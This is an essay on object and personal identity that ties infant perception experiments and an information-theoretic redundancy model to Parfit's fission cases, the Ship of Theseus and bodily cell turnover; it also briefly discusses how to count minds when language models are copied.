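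Infants may look longer at an event only because it is visually more interesting. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* therefore measured infants' pupils, which can widen in surprise. The test detected expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10. Its success with the older group makes the negative result at 10 months more informative, though other looking-time experiments with a similar logic have found positive results in younger infants.

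Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found in *Early knowledge of object motion* that infants of 6 and 10 months inferred that a hidden object would move along a connected, unobstructed path. Infants under 8 months didn't seem to expect the motion to be smooth.

### Counting objects by how they move

If infants track objects along connected paths, a gap in a path should make them see two objects where they would otherwise see one. *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) tested this on infants about 4 months old. The infants watched a stage with two narrow screens 10 cm apart. In the continuous event, a cylinder passed behind the first screen, crossed the gap and passed behind the second. In the discontinuous event, one cylinder went behind the first screen and, after a pause, an identical one came out from behind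 the second. The two events had the same timing and differed visibly only in whether anything crossed the gap.

Each infant watched one event repeatedly until the infant lost much of its interest or had seen 14 trials. The experimenters then removed the screens and alternately showed one cylinder and two cylinders. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so those who had seen a single object should look longer at two, and those who had seen two objects should look longer at one. A control group saw only the test displays.

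The first experiment had 24 infants and the second had 47. In the second, the researchers changed the one-cylinder display so that its motion and noise matched the rhythm of the two-cylinder display. The table gives the infants' average preference for two cylinders, measured as a difference in the logarithm of looking time.

| What the infants had watched | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
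| Continuous event | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Neither event (control) | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Discontinuous event | −0.19 | 0.07 |

The continuous and discontinuous groups differed significantly in both experiments (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004). However, only the discontinuous group differed significantly from the control group in the first experiment, and only the continuous group did in the second. Spelke and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap affected how infants perceived the objects' identity, but they draw no firm conclusion about how many objects the infants saw in either event.

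In a third experiment, eight infants watched a cylinder disappear behind a single screen 20 cm wide and reappear 2.4 seconds later, exactly as expected from its speed. Afterwards they showed almost no preference (0.02), as if they couldn't tell how many objects there had been. Even adults had no strong impression of a single object. A fourth experiment, in which the time behind the screen didn't match the speed, also gave no evidence that infants use smoothness of motion to judge whether they are seeing the same object.

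Wilcox and Schweinle (2003), in *Infants' use of speed information to individuate objects in occlusion events*, dispute how general this is. They also got a negative result with 4-month-olds in one task, but with a more sensitive task they found that even younger infants can use speed to tell objects apart. Failure on one task may therefore reflect the task's difficulty more than a missing concept.

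The discontinuous event tests redundancy because the first cylinder's movements predicted the second's perfectly. Anyone who had watched a few rounds could work out the position of either cylinder from the other, just as they could with two pieces of a chair. Yet adults reported two objects, and the infants reacted differently than they did to the continuous event. Evidently, shared information about position is not enough to make two things one object. The theory can accommodate this result because the distance between the cylinders kept changing, so they shared no lasting geometry.

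### When parts stop moving together

The same principle applies to partly hidden objects. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth* describes a finding by Kellman and Spelke (1983), who showed 16-week-old infants an object whose middle was behind a block. When the visible ends moved sideways together, the infants later treated a complete object as familiar. Without such motion, they were equally interested in a complete object and a broken one. Later experiments found the same effect for vertical movement and for movement towards or away from the infant.

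Ullman's scheme for sorting points into objects would merge a cup and a chair into one object if the cup had always stood on that chair, and infants make the same mistake. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues report in *Gestalt relations and object perception* that infants perceived two adjacent objects as one unit when both were still or moved together, and as two when they moved differently. Differences in colour, texture and shape didn't seem to help them find the boundary.

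Shivkumar, DeAngelis and Haefner measured how adults' perception changes as two groups of dots gradually stop moving together (*Hierarchical motion perception as causal inference*). Their model describes each element's velocity as the velocity of a group plus the element's velocity relative to that group. It assumes that this relative velocity is usually exactly zero, which is realistic since most parts of most things stay still relative to the whole.

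Five observers used a dial to report the direction of a patch of green dots surrounded by patches of red dots. The red dots moved horizontally. The green dots moved at the same horizontal speed but also vertically, so their path was tilted by 0 to 45 degrees. At a tilt of 2.5 degrees, observers' answers were biased toward the red dots' direction, as if all the dots belonged to one object. Above 10 degrees, they exaggerated the difference, as if they saw the green dots move relative to the red ones. At about 5 degrees, their answers varied most, and some observers switched between the two interpretations from trial to trial. The model accounted for 92–96% of the variation in the responses.

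This is roughly what we would expect if people give up the concept of a single rigid object when its parts no longer move together. But according to the fitted model, the observers usually still perceived both groups as moving relative to a common frame, and even at 45 degrees they gave almost no weight to the possibility that the groups were unrelated. They seem to have replaced the rigid object with something more like a jointed body.

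A stronger test would vary shared information and physical connection separately. Researchers could show people two blocks joined by a hidden link, adjust how much play the link has, and calculate how many bits each block's pose reveals about the other's. If redundancy explains people's concept of an object, they should switch from seeing one object to seeing two at about the same number of shared bits, whether the loss comes from a loose hinge, a stretchy link or random shaking. Researchers could also test blocks tied together with a long slack string, which are connected but share little information about their poses, and unconnected blocks that hidden motors move in step, which share all of it. If people counted the tied blocks as one object and the synchronised blocks as two, connection would explain their concept better than redundancy does.

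The same approach would work for melting. Suppose someone watches an ice figure begin to drip before a screen hides it. They should still expect about the same amount of water behind the screen, but the longer the figure stays hidden, the less it should surprise them to find no figure. If they were still surprised long after the figure must have lost its shape, they would still be using the concept after the shared variables had gone.

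## One person becoming two

Philosophers have imagined one person becoming two, each with all the memories, character and bodily traits of the original. When a chair snaps, by contrast, each half keeps only part of the chair. Nobody can divide a human being this way, but the imagined cases are useful because they separate variables that normally go together, such as a person's memories, body and location.

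### Two men who remember being Guy Fawkes

The best-known early example is in Bernard Williams's *Problems of the Self* (1973). A quiet, churchgoing man called Charles wakes up loud and blasphemous, and claims to remember doing things he never did. Investigators find that all his claims fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, and that some explain facts that had puzzled historians. One might conclude that Charles has become Fawkes.

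Williams then supposes that the same thing happens to Charles's brother Robert. They can't both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be in two places at once and the brothers would be one man. Nothing favours either brother, so the best description is that both have become like Fawkes, or somehow know all about him. But Charles is related to Fawkes in the same way whether or not Robert has changed. Williams therefore thinks we have no good reason to say that Charles is Fawkes, even when only Charles has changed.

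Identity is one-to-one, so at most one person today can be Fawkes. Any number of people could make claims that fit his life, so making such claims can't be what makes someone Fawkes. Williams adds that the investigators relied on bodies from the start, since they could assemble Fawkes's actions into one life only because witnesses had seen one body doing them.

This principle makes it difficult to define a person by redundancy, because the same redundant variable can be read from different people. Fawkes's character and memories can be read from either Charles or Robert, which is enough, by Williams's standard, to disqualify them as a criterion of identity.

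One objection is that bodies can divide too, as an amoeba does. Williams replies that an investigator checks whether a body is the same one by tracing its history, and a complete history would reveal the split. The investigator would then conclude that neither half is the original. But questioning Charles, however thoroughly, would never reveal that Robert exists. This is a real difference between the two criteria, but it concerns how an investigator finds out about the division, not why the existence of one half should decide whether the other is the original.

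### Parfit's scanner and divided brain

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a machine much like the one in Olson's story about Jane. It scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth, and a second machine builds a copy on Mars. The person who steps out remembers pressing the button and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

In the second half of the story, a new scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart. He speaks to his copy on Mars by video link and learns that he has only a few days to live. The copy promises to look after his family and finish his book. They clearly seem to be two people, since the copy feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself. Parfit nevertheless argues that being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival.

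When a person is copied, only one of the two resulting people has the old body. Parfit removes this asymmetry in *The Unimportance of Identity* by dividing a brain. Some people have lost the use of half their brain and survived with little psychological change. Suppose each half of your brain could support your whole mental life, and surgeons destroy one half and move the other into a body just like yours. If you would survive losing half your brain, and would survive a brain transplant, you should survive both together. Then suppose the surgeons instead transplant both halves, into two different bodies. Each recipient is related to you exactly as the single recipient was, but they are two people, so they can't both be you.

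### A profile copied into two bodies

Suppose a woman's profile consists of 100 yes-or-no traits, such as whether she speaks Italian or fears heights. Each trait is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, so the profile holds 100 bits. A machine copies the profile into two bodies, with a 1% chance of getting each trait wrong, independently in each body. X1 is everything an observer can learn about the traits of the first body, X2 is the same for the second, and Λ is the original profile.

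Each body has one wrong trait on average, but an observer who examines only one body can't tell which trait is wrong. The uncertainty per trait is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or 0.081 bits, so the redundancy error is about 8 of the 100 bits. The mediation error is zero because the machine's mistakes in one body are unrelated to its mistakes in the other. The old profile is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two bodies, which share about 86 bits of information.

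Examining both bodies reduces the uncertainty about the old profile to about 2 bits. The bodies differ on two traits on average, and each difference shows that the machine made a mistake on that trait in one of the bodies, but not which one.

Anyone who knew the woman well enough could also recognise her profile in either body and so tell that it came from her. A stranger would match her on about 50 traits, and the chance that a given stranger matches on 90 or more is below one in ten million billion.

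Her location is different. Before the copying, seeing a hand or a face was enough to locate her. Suppose each body now wakes up in one of 1,000 towns, chosen independently. There are now two locations of about 10 bits each, and seeing one body doesn't tell you where the other is. If we added the first body's location to the latent, someone who saw only the second body would have 18 bits of uncertainty instead of 8.

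Let O be which of the two is the original woman. If no observation depends on O, an observer who has examined both bodies still has the full 1 bit of uncertainty about it, as with Black's two iron spheres.

The new scanner differs because one body contains the old matter. If a laboratory can recognise that matter, it can examine either body alone and tell which of the two has it. "Which body has the old matter" is then perfectly redundant, and it belongs in the natural latent along with the profile. This doesn't settle the disagreement about the scanner, because people on both sides already know where the old matter is and disagree about whether the traveller goes with it.

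The two women start to differ as soon as they wake up. Call them Ann and Beth, and suppose that each forms 30 bits of new memories in the first week. A researcher then interviews each of them twice, and every interview reveals all of the woman's traits and new memories. Beyond the old profile, Ann's two interviews share her 30 bits of new memories and 8 bits from the machine's mistakes in copying her, for a total of 38 bits. An interview with Ann and an interview with Beth share nothing beyond the old profile.

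The natural latent again depends on the choice of observables. For Ann's two interviews, it is Ann's present profile, and for Beth's two, it is Beth's. For one interview with each, it is approximately the profile of the woman they both came from. The theory gives no reason to single out one of these three variables as the person.

Old traits change as well. The table assumes that each trait in each body has a further 1% chance of flipping every year.

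| Years since the copying | Uncertainty about the old profile after seeing one body | Information the two bodies share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 bits | 86 bits |
| 10 | 47 bits | 32 bits |
| 30 | 78 bits | 6 bits |

After 30 years, Ann and Beth have little more in common than strangers do. But the middle column would be the same if the machine had made only one copy, because how much Ann reveals about the old profile doesn't depend on whether Beth exists. This supports Parfit's premise that each recipient's relation to you is the same in the single and double transplants. Measuring redundancy can therefore show what the two women inherited and how fast they lose it, but not whether either of them is numerically identical to the original.

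### Who the original becomes

Parfit thinks that you are neither of the two recipients, and that this hardly matters. He imagines a community in which every child has a twin, and children who lose their twin suffer psychological harm. One year, some mothers have triplets. It would be silly for them to mourn that their children have no twins, since what matters is having at least one sibling. Similarly, Parfit thinks that what matters in survival is that at least one future person has your psychology and enough of your brain, and that having two such people means only that neither can be called you.

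Parfit's argument assumes that if your identity just consists in certain physical and psychological facts, only those facts can matter. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that a particular connection between brain states, for example, may matter only because it helps make someone *you*. If only the underlying facts could matter, and everything consists in the motions of particles, none of which matters in itself, then nothing would matter. Parfit replies that identity is much more closely tied to the facts it consists in than ordinary facts are to particles. Someone who knew all about the brain and the memories, and understood the word "person", could work out all the facts about identity, whereas knowing how particles move isn't enough to work out the important facts about someone's life. This answers the worry about particles, but it doesn't show that Johnston is wrong about identity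 itself, and someone who cares most about still being there will not agree that nothing is missing when one person becomes two.

Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory keeps identity important by letting it depend on a comparison between candidates. You are whichever later person continues you most closely, if the continuation is close enough. If two people tie for closest, you are neither of them. In the new scanner's case, the man who walks out of the cubicle on Earth is presumably the traveller, because he has the old body and the old mind. If he had died in the cubicle, the copy might have been the traveller instead.

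This makes your survival depend on someone else. Suppose you wake up with half of the original brain while a surgeon in the next room is about to transplant the other half. If the surgeon drops it, you are the original, and if the transplant succeeds, you are a new person, although you and your past are the same in both cases. Many philosophers think that whether x is y should depend only on x and y. In the textbook *Personal Identity* (Noonan, 2003), this "only x and y" principle is central to a chapter against Nozick's theory.

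Small differences cause a related problem. If closeness were the number of traits copied correctly, Ann and Beth would tie only about 31% of the time. Otherwise, one of them would be the original because the machine had made fewer mistakes with her, usually one or two fewer. Nozick can avoid this by requiring a clear margin or by giving some traits more weight, but the result then depends on where someone sets the margin.

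David Lewis held that there were two people all along, so survival doesn't depend on whether a rival exists. On his view, a person is a series of stages over time. Before the operation, two such series share all their stages, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. Both people survive the operation, and neither becomes two people.

Oddly, this means that the number of people in a hospital bed today depends on what surgeons do tomorrow. If they cancel the operation, there was only ever one. Lewis replied that in everyday life we count people who share their present stage as one, so a nurse who counts one patient makes no mistake. The redundancy account does not help decide between these counts, because before the operation every observation is the same whether there are two patients or one.

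*The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered* presents a harder case. Tom stays awake while surgeons divide him, and calms himself throughout by thinking that grass is green. Both of the resulting men are still thinking it when they notice each other. Tom's single thought can't have become both of theirs, since they have two, and there is no reason to say it became one rather than the other. It didn't end either, because nothing interrupted it.

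If Lewis's solution for persons were applied to thoughts, two thoughts would have shared their early stages. But the philosopher Peter Geach argued that a thought doesn't have stages as a journey does. Nobody thinks "grass" first and "green" later, because anyone who has the thought has all of it at once. The paper concludes that the most promising answer is that Tom was having two complete thoughts from the start, both realised by the same state of his brain, though he would have noticed only one. The puzzle affects every theory of division, but it removes much of the advantage of Lewis's theory, which was supposed to explain division without such surprises.

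On the organism view, which Eric Olson defends, you are the unconscious animal that the surgeons leave behind, so neither recipient is you.

The usual objection about transplants is stronger when there are two recipients. Suppose a woman robs a bank and then has the operation. Both recipients remember the robbery and look forward to spending the money, yet on this view neither of them did it, and the only robber is lying unconscious in the hospital. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olson can reply that responsibility and concern for the future follow psychological continuity rather than identity. Another defender, David DeGrazia, points out that psychological continuity and identity almost always go together in the world as we know it. Olson's reply is consistent, but it requires him to give up the idea that identity is what people care about, as Parfit does.

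The remaining answer is that you survive as both recipients and are in two places at once. Philosophers usually reject this because identity is transitive. If Ann is the original and Beth is the original, then Ann is Beth, so when Ann is asleep and Beth is awake, one woman is both asleep and awake. A defender could say that she is asleep in one town and awake in another, just as a road can be wide in one town and narrow in the next. But then hardly anything about her, even whether she knows where her keys are, would be true without specifying a town.

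Parfit described a case in which this answer seems natural. Someone taking a mathematics exam temporarily disconnects the two halves of his brain, tries a different method with each, and then reconnects them. Most of us would say he did all the work himself. Parfit thought we couldn't say the same about two bodies that might live at opposite ends of the Earth.

### How people judge duplicates

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested whether ordinary people agree. They gave 100 Americans a story about a man called Derek who steps into a teletransporter on Earth. In one version, he wants to visit his wife on Venus, and a figure steps out there and hugs her. In the other, he wants to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. A figure steps out in each place, and each woman hugs the one who arrives. In both versions, the house on Earth is empty afterwards.

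Of the people who read about two figures, 70% said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. When asked where Derek was at the end, 56% ticked both Venus and Mars, compared with 2% of those who read about one figure. In a second experiment, doctors transplanted the halves of Derek's brain into two bodies grown from his DNA, and 73% said that he hugged both women. Four further experiments varied the story, for example by keeping the two figures apart for up to a week or having their bodies change in different ways, and most people still judged that one man was in two places.

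The result also extends to animals and objects. Weaver and Turri describe earlier studies by other psychologists in which many adults gave the same answer about an animal duplicated by a machine and an iceberg that splits in two. Five- and six-year-old children gave similar answers.

This is good evidence against the claim that everyone's concept of a person rules out being in two places, but weaker evidence that people think one person can be numerically identical to both figures. Each group had only about 50 people, so the true value behind the 56% could easily be between 42% and 70%. More importantly, "the same person" can also mean someone with the same character and memories. A reader who judges by profile would say that Derek hugged his mother, because the figure on Mars has Derek's profile, but might still count two men. Neither of the first two experiments asked how many people there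 were at the end. Researchers could ask this directly, or ask whether the man on Mars is married to the woman on Venus.

If most people judge by profile, redundancy describes their everyday concept fairly well, because both figures reveal the profile. Philosophers who insist on a one-to-one relation are then using a stricter concept than most people do.

### Brains, embryos and flatworms that divide

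Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. This is the nearest thing to Parfit's operation. Parfit explains in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* that psychologists can then test the halves separately, because each half sees only one side of the visual field and controls one arm.

If a tester briefly shows the word "hat" on the left, the patient says they saw nothing, but their left hand picks out a hat from a group of hidden objects. If the tester shows "pencil" on one side and "toothbrush" on the other, each hand searches for its own object and rejects the other hand's. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry, whom Noonan quotes, thought the tests revealed "two independent spheres of conscious awareness". Later tests have made this interpretation less certain, since some patients can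 respond with either hand to things anywhere in view.

In the model's terms, the tester gives each half of the brain a new memory that the other half lacks, just as Ann and Beth each have new memories of their own after the copying. But the patient's division is much smaller than theirs. Outside the laboratory, the patient's eyes move and both halves soon see the same things. The halves also share one body and one location, so friends and doctors can go on treating the patient as one person. The tests make Parfit's thought experiment less fanciful by showing that someone's perception can divide, but they don't show that a person can become two.

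The two halves also differ in most people. The left usually has an adult's command of language and the right only a young child's, although the right can sometimes relearn speech after a stroke. If surgeons transplanted both halves of a typical brain, the recipients would not be equally good copies, and under Nozick's theory the one who could talk might be the original person. Parfit's exact tie requires a brain whose halves have the same abilities, which a minority of people may have.

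Miss Beauchamp, whose doctor published her case in 1906, had the opposite condition: several personalities in one body. Two of them hated smoking and a third loved it. The third knew the thoughts of one of these two and everything the other did, but those two knew about each other only from what the doctor told them. Williams points out that doctors could ask how many personalities she had only because all this behaviour came from a single body. Four sisters who differed in the same ways would have puzzled nobody. Her location was redundant over her parts as usual, but a short conversation revealed only the profile of whichever personality was speaking.

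Identical twins develop when one early embryo splits completely, usually in the first two weeks after fertilisation. The genome passes to both, like the copied profile. But an embryo at that stage has no memories or character, so twinning provides no evidence about what would happen to a person's mind.

Twinning does matter to the organism view, because a living thing has divided and neither twin has an obviously better claim to be the original. If the early embryo was an organism, it either died without leaving a body or survived as one twin rather than the other for no reason. Some defenders answer that a human organism begins only when the embryo can no longer split. That answer covers twinning but not every case of division, because some adult animals divide too.

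Planarian flatworms are the standard example. If you cut one in half, the head grows a new tail and the tail grows a new head, leaving two complete worms. Some species reproduce by tearing themselves in two. The head end keeps the old brain, but the tail end has to grow a new one. Some experimenters have reported that worms trained before losing their heads relearn the task faster once a new head has grown, although early results proved hard to repeat. If the effect is real, some of what the worm learned is encoded redundantly across its body. That wouldn't be enough to make the tail end the old worm, just as knowing about the gunpowder isn't enough to make Robert Guy Fawkes.

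People already make exact copies of language models, and philosophers disagree about what to count as one mind when they do. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several candidates, including a single running instance of a model, the model itself, and either of these combined with a persona (a character the model adopts). Other philosophers had rejected the model because it behaves so differently in different contexts. The paper proposes that if personas occupy distinct regions inside the model, each could be a separate mind, made up of the machinery that produces that persona's behaviour. On the rival view, a mind begins and ends with an instance, even though the machinery remains. This case has the same structure as Ann and Beth's, except that the copying is exact. Someone can infer the persona from any of many conversations, but what a user said in one conversation is missing from the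 others. This difference in redundancy doesn't determine which of these variables is the mind.

### What further observation could settle

Several of these disagreements are partly about discoverable facts. Brain research could show whether anyone's brain has two halves that could each support a full adult mind, and so whether Parfit's tie is possible. Biologists who saw an unfamiliar animal split could find out whether it was reproducing or going through a normal stage of its development. Parfit accepts that this would help determine whether the animal had survived, and that the question would then not be merely about words. He denies that the same reasoning applies to his own cases, because artificial operations aren't part of anyone's natural development.

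The theory that each person has an indivisible soul could be partly testable. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit says that if such a soul carried our memories and character, then replacing more and more of a brain would at some point destroy them all at once. Division could also test the theory. If surgeons divided 20 people whose brains had two equally capable halves, and only one of the two recipients in each case woke up with any of the old memories, this would be strong evidence that something indivisible had gone to one side. If both recipients always remembered the same past, a believer could still say that only one of them had the soul, but the soul would no longer explain what anyone remembers.

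No operation could show whether Parfit is right, or Lewis, or someone who thinks that the original survives as both. All three expect each recipient to wake up, give the original's name and describe the same childhood. Seeing both recipients do this should therefore not change an observer's confidence in any of the theories. The recipients can't tell either, because both have the same evidence for being the original.

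A court would still have to decide which of the two owns the house. Parfit would consider any rule it adopted a decision rather than a discovery. Someone who believes that identity is a further fact would think the court might have given the house to the wrong person without anyone ever being able to find out.

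## Replacement of parts over time

When a person divides, the two candidates for being the original appear at the same moment. Gradually replacing a ship's planks can also produce two candidates, and it takes only ordinary carpentry. Plutarch describes how the Athenians preserved the ship of their hero Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted, while philosophers argued about whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by imagining that someone keeps every plank the carpenters remove and later reassembles them in the same order. If both the repaired ship and the reassembled one are the original, there are "two ships numerically the same, which is absurd".

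*The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, by Rose, Machery and colleagues, describes the usual diagnosis that two criteria conflict. The repaired ship has continuity of form with the original, and the reassembled ship has continuity of matter.

### A ship with marked planks

A simple model quantifies both criteria. A ship has 1,000 planks, each with a one-bit mark, such as a notch on either its left or right edge. Each year, every plank has a 5% chance of being replaced, and each replacement gets a new random mark. Carpenters cut each new plank to fit, so the ship's plan, which takes 500 bits to describe, never changes.

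Half of the new marks match the old ones by chance, so after one year about 2.5% of the marks differ. An observer who knows this year's marks has 0.169 bits of uncertainty about each of next year's (−0.025 log₂ 0.025 − 0.975 log₂ 0.975). The marks in the two years therefore share about 831 of their 1,000 bits.

| Years apart | Original planks left | Information the marks share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 831 bits |
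| 5 | 774 | 491 bits |
| 13.5 | 500 | 189 bits |
| 50 | 77 | 4 bits |

The information disappears faster than the wood, because an observer can't tell which of the matching marks are on old planks.

When the two years are 50 years apart, the plan is a very good natural latent. Either year reveals it exactly, and it leaves only 4 bits of correlation unexplained, less than 1% of the information the two years share. For consecutive years, the plan is just as redundant but fails mediation badly, leaving 831 bits unexplained, more than the plan itself contains. Adding the earlier year's marks to the latent would remove this error, but someone who saw only the later year would then have 169 bits of uncertainty about the 1,500-bit latent.

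The ship fits Wentworth and Lorell's general account of such systems, as does the chair, whose geometry lasts while its pose gets scrambled. The time between observations matters because one year is too short to scramble the marks, while a thousand years of small mistakes by carpenters might scramble the plan as well.

An observer who notices more detail has to wait longer for the plan to become a mediator. Suppose the grain of each plank holds 50 bits, enough to recognise the plank individually. After 50 years, the 77 remaining planks give the ship's earlier and later states about 3,450 bits in common, so the plan is far from being a mediator. The information shared through the grain takes about 180 years to fall to 4 bits. Two people who examine the same ship in different detail may therefore disagree about when its plan becomes its only connection to its past.

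### Connections and chains of connections

Parfit distinguishes two relations between a person's past and present. **Connectedness** consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. **Continuity** consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A single link isn't strong enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a volunteer receives someone else's memory of walking in Antarctica, which surely doesn't turn the volunteer into that person. Similarly, nailing one of Theseus's planks to a fishing boat doesn't make it his ship.

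In the plank model, suppose two years are strongly connected if they share at least half their planks. Years 0 and 13 are then strongly connected, as are years 13 and 26, 26 and 39, and 39 and 52. This chain makes year 52 continuous with year 0, but the marks in those two years share only about 3 or 4 bits.

The links of the chain need not all share a variable. In Reid's example, the boy and the officer share the memory of the apples, and the officer and the general share the memory of the flag, but the three have no memory in common. In general, a variable that is redundant over the whole chain must be recoverable from both ends, so it can't contain more information than the ends share. For the marks over 50 years, that limit is about 4 bits. The plan is the exception because the carpenters copy it at every step.

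Continuity comes closer to satisfying weak redundancy, which allows for one missing observation. Suppose the latent is the complete record of the marks in each year from year 0 to year 50, which holds about 9,400 bits. If one year in the middle is missing, the years on either side determine all but about 56 bits of that year's record. But losing ten years in a row leaves about 1,100 bits uncertain, and losing all but one year makes most of the record unrecoverable. The full record mediates only because it lists every observation, so it is hardly a useful summary.

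Doubrovinski measures each step in a chain by the bits needed to compute either state from the other, and the whole chain by its largest step. The largest step in 50 years of ordinary repairs is about 169 bits, whereas replacing every plank in one night takes a step of about 1,000 bits. Doubrovinski proves that if one chain leads from A to B and another from B to C, and neither has a step above a given size, then a chain within the same limit leads from A to C. Shared information doesn't have this property, as the example of the general and the boy shows.

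The weakness of chains is that they can lead anywhere. Carpenters who altered the plan a little each year could turn the ship into a windmill without ever making a large change in one step. We might say that one thing had lasted throughout and had stopped being a ship, but no one could tell this by examining the windmill.

### Hobbes's second ship

At a replacement rate of 5% a year, the last original plank leaves the ship after about 146 years on average. Suppose someone then builds a second ship from the old planks. This ship shares 1,500 bits with the original, 500 from the plan and 1,000 from the marks on the planks. The repaired ship shares only the 500 bits from the plan, so the second ship matches the original more closely if we compare only the finished ships.

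This comparison leaves out the repaired ship's advantage in continuity. Its hull has followed an unbroken path, so anyone who knew where it was one day could have made a good guess about where it would be the next. It has also had the plan the whole time, while the old planks spent up to a century and a half in a shed without forming a ship. The second ship therefore has the marks, the repaired ship has the continuous path, and both end up with the plan.

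In *Hobbes' Ship of Theseus*, Lundgren (2025) argues from intuitions about ordinary events that the reassembled ship is the original. He also argues that if someone destroys the old planks instead, the original survives as the repaired ship, as long as no lost part was too significant.

Wentworth's method for tracking a flower, whose molecules also change, supports both verdicts in this model. The method looks for a boundary that lets out little information. If the old planks are in the shed, a boundary that follows the hull lets out 1,500 bits, because the old planks outside it still have their marks and their shapes reveal the plan. A boundary that follows the old planks lets out only the 500 bits of the plan, which the new planks copy. If someone burns the old planks, the boundary around the hull lets out nothing. But if the planks are in the shed, a boundary around both the hull and the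 shed also lets out nothing, so the method may find a third object that contains both ships.

Lundgren's position has the same drawback as Nozick's theory of persons. Whether the ship in the harbour is the one Theseus sailed depends on whether someone burned the old planks stored in a shed, so even a sailor who had spent years on board couldn't tell by inspecting every plank of the ship.

Doubrovinski does not choose between the repaired ship and the reassembled one. Before the repairs, damage to any part of the ship can affect both later ships, so there is one individual. Once the old planks are in the shed, damage to them affects only the reassembled ship, and damage to the hull affects only the repaired one, so there are now two individuals descended from one. The question of which is the original has no answer beyond this descent. This describes the history completely, but a museum that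 has promised to display Theseus's ship would still have to pick one.

### Objects with a rule for their parts

The philosopher Kit Fine tries to include change of parts in his account of what an object is. Koslicki (2008), in *A Different Kind of Whole*, explains the two objections that led him to this view. On the standard theory of parts and wholes, a ham sandwich is just the sum of its ham and bread, and a sum exists whenever any of its parts does. The sandwich would then exist as soon as the ham did, before anyone had made it. Counting only the times when the sandwich exists would give it absurd parts. The sum of the ham and Cleopatra coincides with the ham for as long as the sandwich lasts, so that sum, which includes Cleopatra, would be part of the sandwich.

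Fine distinguishes two kinds of whole. A **rigid embodiment** consists of particular things in a particular arrangement and exists exactly when those things are in that arrangement. A **variable embodiment** has a principle that determines what it consists of at each time. The water in a river is an example, because its principle determines that it consists of different water every day. A car is another example. At any moment, its principle determines that it consists of a particular engine, chassis and wheels in a suitable arrangement, and each of those is a variable embodiment with changing parts of its own.

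Fine's definitions allow both answers to Hobbes's puzzle. The original planks in their original arrangement are a rigid embodiment, which ceases to exist when the carpenters replace the first plank and exists again once the old planks are back together. The thing the carpenters maintain is a variable embodiment, which never stops existing. On the first day, both were in the same place in the harbour, and people called them by one name because they had no reason to distinguish them.

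Koslicki's main objection is that Fine allows far too many principles. One principle might pick out a car until midnight and a bunch of flowers on another continent afterwards, and Fine's rule implies that an object corresponds to it. Fine suggests that we needn't take all these objects so seriously, because the principles may be partly conceptual. Koslicki replies that trees and people would then be no more real than the car that becomes flowers. Koslicki also thinks it simpler to say that objects have different parts at different times, without adding a special kind of whole.

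Redundancy could supply the missing restriction by admitting only principles that pick out things sharing a lot of information at neighbouring times. The principle that picks out the car at 11.59 and the flowers at midnight fails, because the two share no information. The principle for the repaired ship passes, because the ship has 1,331 bits in common from one year to the next. The restriction would make Fine's theory more selective, but it wouldn't settle Hobbes's puzzle, because a principle that picks out the old planks as they are moved into the shed also passes.

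### Cells, tissues and traits

The human body replaces its parts at very different rates. The biologists Ron Sender and Ron Milo estimate that a body makes about 330 billion new cells a day, or about 1% of its total. Nearly all are blood cells and cells that line the gut. A red blood cell lasts about four months, while a cell on the surface of the gut lasts only a few days.

Some parts of the body last a lifetime, so the popular belief that the whole body renews itself every seven years is wrong. Jonas Frisén, a Swedish stem cell researcher, and colleagues dated human cells using radioactive carbon-14 from nuclear weapons tests, which roughly doubled the amount in the air by the early 1960s. The amount has fallen since. A cell's DNA contains carbon from about the time the cell formed, so its carbon-14 level indicates the cell's age. They found that neurons in the cerebral cortex are about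 as old as the person. Heart muscle cells renew at about 1% a year at age 25 and less than half that rate at 75, so most of them last a lifetime. The core of the eye's lens and the enamel of the teeth also date from early life.

Bodies also differ from the marked ship in that a new cell copies the genome of the cell it came from, whereas a new plank gets a random mark. Body cells typically gain ten to fifty mutations a year. Even at the higher rate, 50 years of copying would alter fewer than one in two million of the genome's six billion letters. The genome therefore resembles the ship's plan, and so does a fingerprint, which grows back in the same pattern although the outer skin renews itself about once a month. Memories persist partly because the neurons that hold them are long-lasting, but many of the proteins at the connections between those neurons last only days or weeks, so something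 also has to keep restoring the pattern.

Psychological traits are less stable than a genome. When Ian Deary and colleagues gave 101 Scots aged 77 the same intelligence test they had taken at school at 11, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.63. For scores that follow a bell curve, this is only about 0.4 bits of shared information. In another Scottish study, teachers' ratings of 14-year-olds' character had no significant direct correlation with ratings of the same people at 77, but this is a weak test because different people gave the ratings at each age.

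The natural latent between the girl of 15 and the woman of 50 would consist mostly of bodily features and lasting memories that can be recovered at both ages. It would include only part of her character. From one week to the next, the woman's mood, plans and recent conversations also link her states, just as the marks link neighbouring years of the ship.

### The combined spectrum

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a range of operations that he calls the combined spectrum. The operations are alternatives, not stages of one treatment. In the first, surgeons replace none of his cells. In each operation further along the range, they replace a slightly larger proportion with cells modelled on those of the actress Greta Garbo at 30, so that his body and mind become more like hers. In the last, they destroy him and make a copy of Garbo out of new matter.

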